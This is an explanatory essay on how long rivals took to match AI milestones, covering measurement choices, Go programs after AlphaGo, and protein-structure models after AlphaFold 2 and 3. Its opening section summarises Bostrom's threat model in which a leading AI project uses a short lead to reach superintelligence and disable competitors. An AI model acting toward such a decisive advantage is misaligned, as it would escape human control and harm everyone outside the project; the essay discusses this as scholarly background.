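# How quickly rivals have matched landmark AI results, from AlphaGo to reasoning models

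## How the time between an AI result and its match is measured

A catch-up interval is the time from one developer's result in artificial intelligence (AI) to the first rival result that matches it. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes far more accurately than any earlier method. The American company OpenAI built language models, which are programs that produce text, including GPT-3 (2020), GPT-4 (2023) and o1 (2024). Rivals have since matched all of these results. How long that took is hard to say, because a result has several possible dates and people mean different things by a match.

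In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get a long enough lead to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority, technological and otherwise, to dominate the world completely. The answer depends largely on how fast AI improves during the lead. In one of his scenarios, a project takes a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach the point where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would get there while its nearest rival was still three months short of the nine-month point, and could gain a decisive advantage if it used its lead to disable its competitors.

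Bostrom also looked for precedents in six strategic technologies of the twentieth century. The gap between the first superpower to develop each one and the second ranged from one month (putting a person in space) to 60 months (missiles with several separately aimed warheads). For the atomic bomb, it was 49 months. He thought imitation generally narrows a leader's lead, though a follower who falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's advances well enough to copy them.

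Others doubt that a lead of this kind would decide much. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), objected that new technologies usually diffuse, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A lead could also become lasting more slowly, through the economy. RAND, an American research institute, models two competing economies to examine when a temporary technological lead feeds back into lasting limits on the rival's ability to compete. All of these arguments require an estimate of how quickly rivals catch up. Bostrom warned that this is hard to estimate for software because developers release it in instalments and competing products often differ somewhat in what they do.

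### Models, weights and benchmarks

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers called weights, or parameters, rather than on rules written by a programmer. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. During training, a computer runs the model on examples, compares its output with the desired output, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates about 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. A rival that knows how to build a model may still have to find the computers for a run of that size, so a long interval between a result and its match can reflect a shortage of chips or money rather than ideas.

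A trained model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. If the developer lets anyone download the weights, the model is open-weight. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's service, if at all. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes open-weight models from open source ones, which come with a licence to use, study, modify and share them for any purpose. People still disagree on whether open source models must also come with their training data and code. This matters for studying catch-up because someone who downloads the weights has the leader's result, but not necessarily the knowledge of how to produce it.

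The usual way to compare two models is with a benchmark. This is a fixed set of tasks, such as a few hundred science questions, on which each model gets a score. The frontier is the best performance that any publicly released model has reached by a given date. A model can be at the frontier in programming and well behind it in mathematics, which is one reason Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

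### When the clock starts and stops

An AI result comes out in stages. The developer finishes training the model, and its staff begin to use it. The developer announces what the model can do, perhaps with a few scores. It may also publish the method or give the public access to the model. Any of these events can mark the start of a catch-up interval, and any of the same events on the rival's side can mark the end.

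A result's completion, announcement and release can be months apart. According to Epoch AI's model table, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so the time a rival took to match it differs by almost four months depending on which date is used. The gap was longer for Gopher, a language model that DeepMind dated to December 2020 but did not describe publicly until December 2021. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), a study for the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimates that DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper nine months sooner, and OpenAI the GPT-3 paper four months sooner. Cottier thought both delays were partly meant to postpone wide access to a powerful model.

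Completion dates are the hardest to find, though developers sometimes mention one in passing. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and its documentation shows that employees had access from 24 February. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) nonetheless used the April date, because the February version may have been different and because outsiders did not know when the competing models had become available internally. That is reasonable for a comparison across many companies, but it means the comparison relies on announcement dates, which the companies choose.

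The right start date depends on the question. Rivals learn from the announcement that the result is possible, and Bostrom observes that a demonstration of feasibility alone can prompt others to start work. They learn the method when it is published, and once the model is released they can study its behaviour or train on its answers. A measure of how fast rivals react should therefore start when they received the relevant information. The completion date matters more for the argument about strategic advantage, because a developer can use a model internally long before anyone else has heard of it.

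Using public dates can even identify the wrong leader. Academic researchers published two founding ideas of public-key cryptography, a family of methods for secret communication between strangers, in 1976 and 1978. Bostrom recounts that cryptographers working for the British state had known both since the early 1970s.

### What counts as a match

Under the strictest definition, a rival matches a result when it rebuilds the system using a method that the leader published or that the rival worked out. A looser definition accepts an equal score achieved by any route, including a different design or much more compute. An equal score shows that the rival has the capability, but not whether it understands the leader's method. A third option is to wait until a rival surpasses the leader, which avoids disputes about how close a score must be to count as a match. For people who worry about misuse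 or want to use the model, the most relevant date may be when an equally good model becomes free to download.

A rival can surpass a result before anyone replicates it. By Cottier's dates, DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 seven months after GPT-3 was published, while a successful replication took 23 months.

Cottier approaches the matter from the other end and classifies the ways in which a result spreads. He calls the spread "diffusion", and it covers trained models as well as code, datasets and ideas. His study concentrates on four mechanisms:

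- Open publication: the original developers make something public themselves, or allow it.
- Replication: someone trains a model from scratch with the same architecture (the layout of the network) as an existing one, and its scores differ by no more than 2% on the same benchmarks.
- Incremental research: someone makes a relatively small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result.
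- Multiple discovery: two developers arrive at the same idea or result independently.

He left out leaks and espionage because neither seemed to have played a part in the cases up to 2022.

The 2% limit deserves some suspicion, since Cottier calls it somewhat arbitrary. He chose it partly because researchers at Meta had described OPT-175B, their replica of GPT-3, as comparable to the original. OPT-175B scored about 2% lower on average over the 14 benchmarks for which both had results, so Cottier says it "just meets" the threshold. The only other explicit attempt he knew of had not succeeded. With a 1% limit, GPT-3 would have had no successful replica when he wrote, and the time taken to match it could not yet have been measured.

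What an interval shows also depends on how the rival matched the result. If the leader publishes the weights, the time until others have the model reflects the leader's policy and reveals very little about anyone's skill. If two laboratories were already pursuing the same approach, the second would have reached the result at about the same time no matter what the first kept secret. Most people who ask how long a lead lasts want to know how long a competitor needs to catch up once it knows what to aim for, and cases of replication and incremental research come closer to measuring that. In practice the cases mix, and outsiders often cannot tell how much a rival took from the leader and how much it already had.

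### Backward-looking and forward-looking gaps

Developers now release new models every few weeks or months, and much of the recent literature has moved from comparing single pairs of models to estimating how far a company, a country, or open-weight models as a group are behind the frontier. There are two ways to define this gap, and scaling01 states both. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier.

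Only the backward-looking gap can be read off existing data. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, reduces it to a formula. Take a follower's model with release date D and score S, and let T be the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least S. Then

gap = D − T.

In June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai scored the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored well above both.

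Two models' scores rarely match exactly. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, scaling01 placed it above OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February, and below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Kimi K3 was 5.29 months behind the first and 4.37 months behind the second. The formula D − T always measures from the model at or above the follower's score, so it gives the shorter figure. A third option is to draw a smooth trend through each side's scores and measure the gap between the lines, which here was about six months. Trend lines use more of the data but hide any sudden break in it.

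A more serious difficulty is that the backward-looking gap contains no information about levels the follower has not reached, because T exists only for a score the follower already has. Claude Mythos Preview had been out for more than three months when Kimi K3 appeared, and by scaling01's estimate no Chinese model was near it. That gap was not included in the figure of four to five months, which would have been the same if Mythos Preview had been twice as far ahead. scaling01 estimated the gap by extending the Chinese trend, which gave a match in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced. This forecast has a range of roughly nine to 14 months even if one accepts the trend, and it starts from a score for Mythos Preview that scaling01 had to convert from Anthropic's own scale.

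An average over only the gaps that followers have closed tends to be too short when slower followers have yet to catch up. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive. Those patients have no survival time yet, and an average over the others makes the disease look deadlier than it is. Calculating the gap daily helps a little. Epoch AI does this for every day of the period it studies, so a follower that releases nothing falls a day further behind each day. If an analyst calculates the gap only when a follower releases a model, a follower that has stalled adds no more data.

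### An example with dates

Suppose that two invented companies, Alder and Birch, each build a model that scores 80% on the same benchmark. Alder is first.

| Event | Alder | Birch | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training finishes | 10 January 2025 | 10 September 2025 | 8 months |
| Company announces the score | 10 April 2025 | 10 October 2025 | 6 months |
| Public can use the model | 10 July 2025 | 10 October 2025 | 3 months |

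All three intervals are correct. Alder was eight months ahead in capability, but it waited six months to release its model and Birch waited only one, so an outsider who knew only the release dates would see a three-month lead. Mixing the two kinds of date adds to the confusion, because nine months passed between the end of Alder's training and Birch's release.

Suppose Alder releases a second model, which scores 90%, on 10 October 2025, the same day Birch releases its first. The backward-looking gap that day is three months, as it would have been without Alder's new model. If Birch takes until 10 August 2026 to reach 90%, the forward-looking gap on 10 October 2025 is ten months, but nobody could have known that at the time. A chart of closed gaps would keep showing three months until August 2026.

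## Go programs after AlphaGo, 2016 to 2019

Go is a good first case because most of the dates are public, and because DeepMind published its methods and left others to rebuild the programs. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, and each tries to surround more territory. A player typically has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. Before AlphaGo, the best programs played like strong amateurs.

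### How AlphaGo worked

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) used two neural networks to narrow AlphaGo's search. The policy network takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. They trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the human expert's move 57% of the time, then improved a copy by making it play against earlier versions of itself. The value network takes a position and estimates who will win. They trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, because it had memorised the outcomes when trained on whole games.

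Both networks guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one simulated line of play at a time. In each position s, the search follows the move a with the highest total of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that played the move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is how often the search has tried it. The search therefore starts with moves that the policy network gives a high probability and shifts towards moves with good average results. When AlphaGo reaches a new position, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick, crude game played to the end. After the search, it plays the move it tried most often.

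A version of AlphaGo running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 GPUs (graphics chips, which also suit neural networks) beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 on 5–9 October 2015. DeepMind withheld the result until its paper was ready, and *Nature* published the paper on 28 January 2016. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in a match that Wikipedia dates to 9–15 March 2016. In January 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. That May, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world number one, in Wuzhen, China. Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced in *AlphaGo's next move* that this had been its final match event. They hoped other developers would use DeepMind's papers to build strong programs of their own.

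### Learning without human games

DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero on 18 October. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, replaced the two networks with one, dropped the quick games, and used no human games at all. Their program starts with random moves and plays against itself, running a search before every move. The search usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone, which gives the network something to learn from. Training reduces the quantity

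l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the error in the network's prediction v of the winner z. The second is large when the network's move probabilities p differ from the search's probabilities π, and the third keeps the weights θ small. A better network makes the next searches stronger, and the cycle repeats. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11.

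*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaGo Zero had tested each new network against the best one so far before using it. AlphaZero skipped this step and updated a single network continuously. It overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol after eight hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's own TPU chips generating games. The finished program won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

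DeepMind released neither code nor weights for these programs. In *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, a talk on Facebook's attempt to rebuild them, Tian estimated that a single GPU would take 15.5 years to generate the 4.9 million games of the three-day run.

### Fine Art and DeepZenGo

The Chinese company Tencent began considering a Go program on 28 January 2016, the day the AlphaGo paper came out. Liu Yongsheng, who led the project, told Synced (2017) that a vice-president messaged him that day to ask whether he was confident he could build one. Liu knew little about the subject and asked for time to read about it. His team of 13 built Fine Art, which "more or less follows" the published AlphaGo architecture and learned from human games as well as self-play. Liu said it took less hardware than DeepMind had reported, but he gave no figures.

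Fine Art's first demo, on 4 March 2016, played like an intermediate amateur. The program first beat a professional on 23 August, and on 4 September it beat another, Ko Reibun, eight games in a row. In November it split two games with Ke Jie and won five of six against Park Junghwan, South Korea's top player. From 14 February 2017 it won about 90% of its games against national and world champions.

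All of these games took place on Tencent's server, and Tencent reported the figures. The UEC Cup, a computer Go tournament in Tokyo on 18–19 March 2017, is better evidence because outsiders organised it. Quartz reported that Fine Art won all 11 of its games there, including two against the runner-up, the Japanese program DeepZenGo. The American Go E-Journal rated both programs as top professional level.

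DeepZenGo had a head start on Fine Art, since it had already won the cup three times. Liu said its developers had added neural networks during the previous year. DeepZenGo also needed far less hardware than AlphaGo had used against Fan Hui. *Games from 10th UEC Cup*, a Go forum thread, quotes Hideki Kato of the Zen team as saying that the program ran on one server with four GPUs. So within 14 months of the AlphaGo paper, at least two other groups had programs of top professional strength.

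### The open replicas

Fine Art and DeepZenGo were proprietary, so anyone who wanted an open program of that strength had to build one. Tanksley and Wunsch (2019) write in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* that attempts to replicate AlphaGo "went nowhere" until AlphaGo Zero, because outsiders could not easily get hundreds of thousands of expert games. Tencent's Fine Art is a counterexample, but Tencent ran a large Go server and had access to databases of human games, so this explanation fits volunteers better than large companies.

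The programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero in 2017, after the AlphaGo Zero paper. Volunteers used their own GPUs to generate its training games, as *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes. By April 2018, Leela Zero was the strongest open-source Go program.

In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) at Facebook rebuilt AlphaZero from DeepMind's papers. The papers left several settings unstated, including the constant that controls how far the search strays from the moves the network rates highest. The team tried several values and settled on 1.5. In April 2018 their prototype played five games against each of four professionals, ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world, and won all 20. It ran on one GPU and took 50 seconds a move, while the professionals had no time limit and earned extra money for winning. The prototype also beat a Leela Zero network from 25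 April by 980 games to 18.

Facebook released the code and the trained model on 2 May 2018. Anyone could then run a superhuman Go program, but nobody could retrain this one from scratch, because the team had changed the code during training. Tian and colleagues therefore trained a new model from scratch on 2,000 GPUs, without changing the code partway through. Training took 16 days, and the model passed superhuman level after nine. The final model was about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. They posted the paper on 12 February 2019, and Facebook AI (2019) announced the new version the next day.

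Tencent released PhoenixGo, an open program, in 2018. It follows the AlphaGo Zero architecture and comes with a trained network, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). PhoenixGo won the 2018 World AI competition, and Tian and colleagues judged it about as strong as Leela Zero.

### KataGo and the fall in cost

David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, built KataGo on the AlphaZero method and described it in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2020). Starting from random play, KataGo overtook the final model of Facebook's ELF OpenGo after 19 days on at most 28 GPUs of the type used for ELF. Its training took about 1.4 GPU-years, compared with 74 for ELF, a roughly 50-fold reduction. Wu also estimated the neural-network computation in each program's self-play games and again found a factor of about 50.

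KataGo and ELF played three matches of 400 games on a single GPU. KataGo won 239 games in the match where both programs searched the same number of positions, and 246 and 254 in the two matches where both had the same time per move. Its win rates of 60% to 64% suggest that it was somewhat stronger than ELF, and it also needed much less computation to train.

To find out where the saving came from, Wu repeated the first two days of training with one change removed at a time and measured how much longer KataGo took to reach the same strength.

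| Change | How it works | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the search | Searches a quarter of moves deeply and the rest quickly, so that the program finishes more games | 1.37 |
| Forced trials | Makes the search try unusual moves, then removes those trials from the training data unless the move was good | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | Gives the network a summary of the whole board | 1.60 |
| Predicting the reply | Trains the network to predict the opponent's next move too | 1.30 |
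| Predicting territory and score | Trains the network to predict who will own each point and by how much they will win | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | Tells the network about features such as stones in danger of capture | 1.55 |

Predicting territory helps because a win or a loss gives very little information about a long game. Territory also shows which corner the network misjudged, so training can correct that error. Varying the depth of the search helps with a related shortage, because each game provides only one result to learn from. Shallow searches let the program play more games, but it learns good moves only from deep searches.

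The six factors multiply to about 9, and the first four, which could carry over to other problems, multiply to about 3.6. That leaves a factor of more than five in the 50-fold saving unexplained. Wu thinks the short runs understated the effect of some of the changes, and attributes part of the rest to differences in infrastructure and implementation. ELF's run may also have been longer than necessary, since Tian and colleagues thought half as much training could have given similar strength.

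DeepMind's main AlphaZero run for Go used about 41 TPU-years by Wu's estimate, though TPU-years and GPU-years are not directly comparable. The number of GPUs needed to play also fell, from 176 for AlphaGo against Fan Hui in 2015 to one for ELF against stronger players in 2018.

The 19-day run probably took place between May and December 2019. Wu's paper does not date the run, but he borrowed one setting from SAI, another replica, whose developers described it in May 2019. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) dates KataGo's victory over ELF to the same year.

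### Measuring strength without a match against AlphaGo

None of these rival programs played AlphaGo. DeepMind reportedly declined an invitation to the 2017 UEC Cup, and two months later it retired the program. Outsiders had no copy of AlphaGo, so they could only infer whether a rival had matched it from games against people and games between the other engines.

Games against humans reveal little about a program's strength once it can beat the best professionals. A program with an 86% chance of winning each game would win 20 in a row about one time in 20, so ELF's perfect record is compatible with anything from a solid advantage to near-invincibility. By the same test, Master's 60–0 record suggests a win rate above 95%, but it doesn't show how much stronger Master was than its opponents. DeepMind's own Elo ratings were 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol, 4,858 for Master and 5,185 for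 the 40-day AlphaGo Zero. All three could beat the best humans, but Zero would almost never have lost to the Lee Sedol version. Handicap games can measure strength a little further above the human level. The Chessprogramming wiki cites an International Go Federation report of January 2018 that Fine Art had beaten Ke Jie after giving him a two-stone start, but there is no AlphaGo result to compare it with.

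Games between engines rank the followers precisely against each other, but they cannot show how strong any of them is relative to AlphaGo. Tian and colleagues call their model "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's 20-block networks, the smaller of the two sizes it had trained. That is a reasonable inference from the similar design and training, but no games support it, and it does not extend to the larger AlphaGo Zero network, which trained for 40 days. Nobody can say whether or when a rival of this period matched that network.

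Chess offered a better comparison because AlphaZero and its followers faced similar opponents. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, in 2017. Tanksley and Wunsch report that Leela Chess Zero, the volunteers' chess replica, won a major engine competition in February 2019 and played about as well as the best conventional programs. That was 14 months after the AlphaZero paper, although the competing programs had changed by then.

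A Go program that is strong on average can still be exploited. Wang and colleagues trained programs that beat KataGo in over 97% of games by luring it into blunders, even though human amateurs could beat those programs.

### Four catch-up intervals

| Follower's result | Stop date | Since DeepMind's matching result | Since the paper the follower built on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional-level rival: Fine Art wins eight straight games against a professional | 4 September 2016 | 11 months (Fan Hui match) | 7 months |
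| Superhuman rival: Fine Art starts winning about 90% of games against champions | 14 February 2017 | 11 months (Lee Sedol match) | 12.5 months |
| Open superhuman engine: Facebook releases ELF OpenGo | 2 May 2018 | 25.5 months (Lee Sedol match) | 6.5 months (AlphaGo Zero paper) |
| Cheap superhuman engine: KataGo overtakes ELF | May to December 2019 | 38 to 45 months (Lee Sedol match) | 19 to 26 months (AlphaGo Zero paper) |

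Fine Art's intervals are based on Tencent's account of games on its own server. The UEC Cup provides independent evidence, and using it as the stop date would lengthen the superhuman interval from 11 months to 12. However, the cup was a contest between programs, so it is better evidence of top professional strength than of superhuman strength.

How long an open engine took to match DeepMind depended mostly on when DeepMind published its methods. AlphaGo Master won its 60 games in January 2017 with a network design and learning algorithm that DeepMind did not explain until the AlphaGo Zero paper that October. ELF came out about 16 months after the games but only six and a half months after the paper. The gap from the paper is 16 months if it is measured to February 2019, when Facebook published a run that others could repeat.

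The 11 months it took for a superhuman rival to appear is also a poor measure of DeepMind's lead at the time. When Fine Art began beating champions regularly in February 2017, Master was already more than 1,100 Elo points above the version that had played Lee Sedol. Fine Art had caught up with the AlphaGo of March 2016, a level DeepMind had reached at most 11 months earlier. How long Fine Art would have needed to match Master was unknown, and no match settled the question because DeepMind retired AlphaGo three months later.

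## Protein structure prediction after AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

Researchers can compare AlphaFold with its rivals by running them on the same proteins and scoring the results. This is a better comparison than was possible in Go, where rival programs never played DeepMind's best version of AlphaGo.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The order of the amino acids fixes the shape, but for half a century nobody could reliably predict the shape from the order. Since 1994, the field has measured its progress through the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021, *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*). Teams predict the shapes of proteins without seeing the laboratory results, and the assessors score the predictions without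 knowing who made them.

The main score, GDT_TS, lays the predicted structure over the measured one and checks how many amino acids are in the right place:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4.

P1 is the percentage of amino acids placed within one ångström of their measured position, P2 is the percentage placed within two, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of a small atom. A perfect prediction scores 100.

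At the fourteenth contest, CASP14, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had an average score of 88 over 96 targets, with a typical error of about 1.5 ångströms, according to *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* compares it with the 145 other entries by z-score, the number of standard deviations by which an entry beats the average. AlphaFold 2's mean z-score was 2.65, compared with 1.00 for the runner-up, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington. The organisers announced the results on 30 November 2020, but AlphaFold 2 was already working that summer, when the teams made their predictions.

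### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 gets much of its information from evolution. It searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close in space.

A network called the Evoformer then works on two tables at once, one containing the alignment and the other containing what the network has inferred about each pair of amino acids. The two tables exchange information. A second network, the structure module, turns the result into three-dimensional coordinates. The program feeds its output back in and repeats the process three times, as *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* outlines. The system is trained end to end, so training uses the error in the final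 coordinates to adjust the weights of every stage.

DeepMind published the full method on 15 July 2021 in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, and released the code and weights with it.

### RoseTTAFold

For the seven and a half months between the contest and the paper, outsiders had little more than DeepMind's conference presentation. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five things that Baker's laboratory learned from it:

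- AlphaFold 2 worked from the alignments themselves rather than from statistics about them.
- It used attention, which can relate distant parts of a sequence, instead of convolution, which looks mainly at neighbours.
- It had two tracks, one for the sequences and one for the distances between amino acids.
- It refined the atomic coordinates with a network whose output turns when its input turns.
- DeepMind had trained it end to end.

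The team did not know AlphaFold 2's exact architecture, loss functions or training details, so it tried many ways of combining the five ideas. A two-track network did considerably better than the laboratory's own CASP14 entry. The team then added a third track, which keeps a draft of the three-dimensional structure while the network is still working on sequences and distances. AlphaFold 2 starts on the coordinates only after it has finished processing the sequences and distances. The three-track network performed better than a two-track network trained on the same data.

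The team called the result RoseTTAFold. It began running on 15 May 2021 in CAMEO, a continuous blind test for prediction servers, and over the next five weeks it outperformed every other server on 69 medium and hard targets. AlphaFold 2 did not take part. The RoseTTAFold paper came out on 15 July, the same day as DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 paper.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses this case as evidence that knowledge spills over between laboratories, and describes the academics as getting "pretty close" to AlphaFold 2 within seven months. The scores it relies on are further apart than that suggests. They come from a chart in the RoseTTAFold paper showing average TM-scores on the CASP14 targets. The TM-score is another measure of how similar two structures are, with 100% for a perfect match. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%, so RoseTTAFold was about twice as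 far from a perfect score. RoseTTAFold also had one advantage, because the contest was over and its test was no longer blind.

Part of the gap may come from hardware. Baek and colleagues could not fit large proteins into their GPUs' memory, so they trained on pieces totalling 260 amino acids. DeepMind reported using several GPUs for days on a single prediction. For a protein of fewer than 400 amino acids, the end-to-end version of RoseTTAFold needed an hour and a half to search databases, then about ten minutes on one GPU to predict the structure. Epoch AI estimates that training RoseTTAFold took roughly 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about half its estimate for AlphaFold 2.

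RoseTTAFold's lower accuracy was enough for some users. Crystallographers can use a good predicted structure as a starting guess when they interpret X-ray data. RoseTTAFold's predictions solved four data sets that this method had previously failed to solve, while predictions from the laboratory's previous program solved none of them.

### OpenFold

RoseTTAFold scored lower than AlphaFold 2 and had a different design, so it was not a match under either the strict or the loose definition. OpenFold, from a team that included Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, came much closer to meeting both definitions.

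After July 2021, most biologists did not need a replica of AlphaFold 2, because they could download and run the original. Retraining it was harder because, as *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* points out, DeepMind had not released the training code or the prepared training data. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2023), in *OpenProteinSet*, rebuilt the data set, which took more than four million hours of computation, far more than a small laboratory could run. They first released it in June 2022, 11 months after the AlphaFold 2 paper, and used it to train OpenFold on 44 A100 GPUs.

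On 90 protein domains from the next contest, CASP15, OpenFold averaged 73.8 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier 88, because CASP14 used different proteins. OpenFold did at least as well as AlphaFold 2 on exactly half of the domains. The averages differ by about 1%, within the 2% that Cottier allowed for a replication, and each has a statistical uncertainty of about five points either way.

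OpenFold still depended partly on DeepMind. AlphaFold 2 was trained partly on its own predictions for proteins of unknown structure, a step called self-distillation. Making those predictions requires a good model, and training one first was too expensive for Ahdritz and colleagues, so they made the predictions with AlphaFold 2's published weights.

Ahdritz and colleagues also trained 15 models for only 10,000 steps each, compared with more than 75,000 in the full run. The short runs averaged 0.866 on lDDT, a score of local accuracy that goes up to 1, and the finished model reached 0.907. A follower with the right design can therefore get near the leader's accuracy with a small fraction of the training. Calling such a result "close" can be misleading, though, since most of the training may be needed for the last small gain in accuracy.

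### AlphaFold 3 and its followers

DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of it, published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. It predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and potential drugs. Its last stage is a diffusion model, which starts with atoms in random positions and moves them step by step towards a plausible structure.

The AlphaFold 3 paper described the method in detail, but this time DeepMind withheld the code and let outsiders use the model only through a restricted website. In November 2024 it released code for running the model and offered the weights to academics for non-commercial work. According to MIT News, scientists criticized the restrictions, which also set off a global race to build a version for commercial use.

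Several teams built systems on the published design. The Chinese company Baidu released HelixFold3 in August 2024, and the American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology posted their paper on Boltz-1 on 20 November, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), and made the whole system free for commercial use. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, published a report on Protenix in January 2025. According to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, the OpenFold group launched its reconstruction, OpenFold3, on 28 October 2025. This was nearly 18 months after AlphaFold 3.

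The early followers had already caught up with AlphaFold 3 on their developers' own tests. *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* reports that AlphaFold 3 was slightly ahead of Boltz-1 and Chai-1 at predicting how proteins bind to each other, but the differences were well within the confidence intervals. The same was true of predicting how proteins bind to ligands, the small molecules that include most drugs. This evidence suggests that rivals took about six months to catch up.

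The results differ for antibodies, where AlphaFold 3 has generally outperformed its rivals. An antibody recognises its target through a flexible and highly variable surface, which makes the structure of the pair hard to predict. Predictions are usually scored with DockQ, which runs from 0 to 1, and count as acceptable from 0.23 and high-quality from 0.80. On FoldBench, a benchmark covering many kinds of complex, AlphaFold 3's predictions were at least acceptable for 47.9% of antibody–antigen pairs, and *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* describes it as far ahead of the other models. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches for modeling antibody and TCR* compared AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 using 100 predictions from each model for every complex. AlphaFold 3 generally did best on all three types of complex tested, two involving antibodies and one involving immune-cell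 receptors. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* found that Boltz-2, released in June 2025, improved on Boltz-1 but was still slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 3.

*SeedFold* (2025) reported in December that another model had reached 53.2% on FoldBench's antibody pairs. In February 2026, ByteDance released Protenix-v1, a new version of its model. *ByteDance Releases Protenix-v1* (2026) says it performs at AlphaFold 3's level with the same training data, model size and computing budget. Biohub (2026), an American research organisation, released ESMFold2 on 27 May.

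Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026), who had built none of the models, provide the best check on these claims. In *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*, they ran four systems, including OpenDDE, an open model from July 2026, on FoldBench. They generated 25 predictions per complex with each system and scored the one with the system's highest confidence score. The table gives the percentage of these top-ranked predictions that were acceptable or, for ligands, correct.

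| Model | Released | Antibody–antigen | Protein–ligand | Protein–protein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | May 2024 | 52.4 | 61.2 | 74.1 |
| Protenix-v1 | February 2026 | 47.7 | 62.7 | 74.5 |
| ESMFold2 | May 2026 | 52.4 | 64.3 | 75.9 |
| OpenDDE | July 2026 | 59.4 | 55.3 | 74.1 |

ESMFold2 was at least as good as AlphaFold 3 on all three. Protenix-v1 trailed AlphaFold 3 on antibodies by eight of the 170 pairs, too few to show which model is better. When averaged over all 25 predictions instead of the chosen one, the two models' results were 43.3% and 42.7%, so most of AlphaFold 3's advantage over Protenix-v1 here came from picking out its better predictions.

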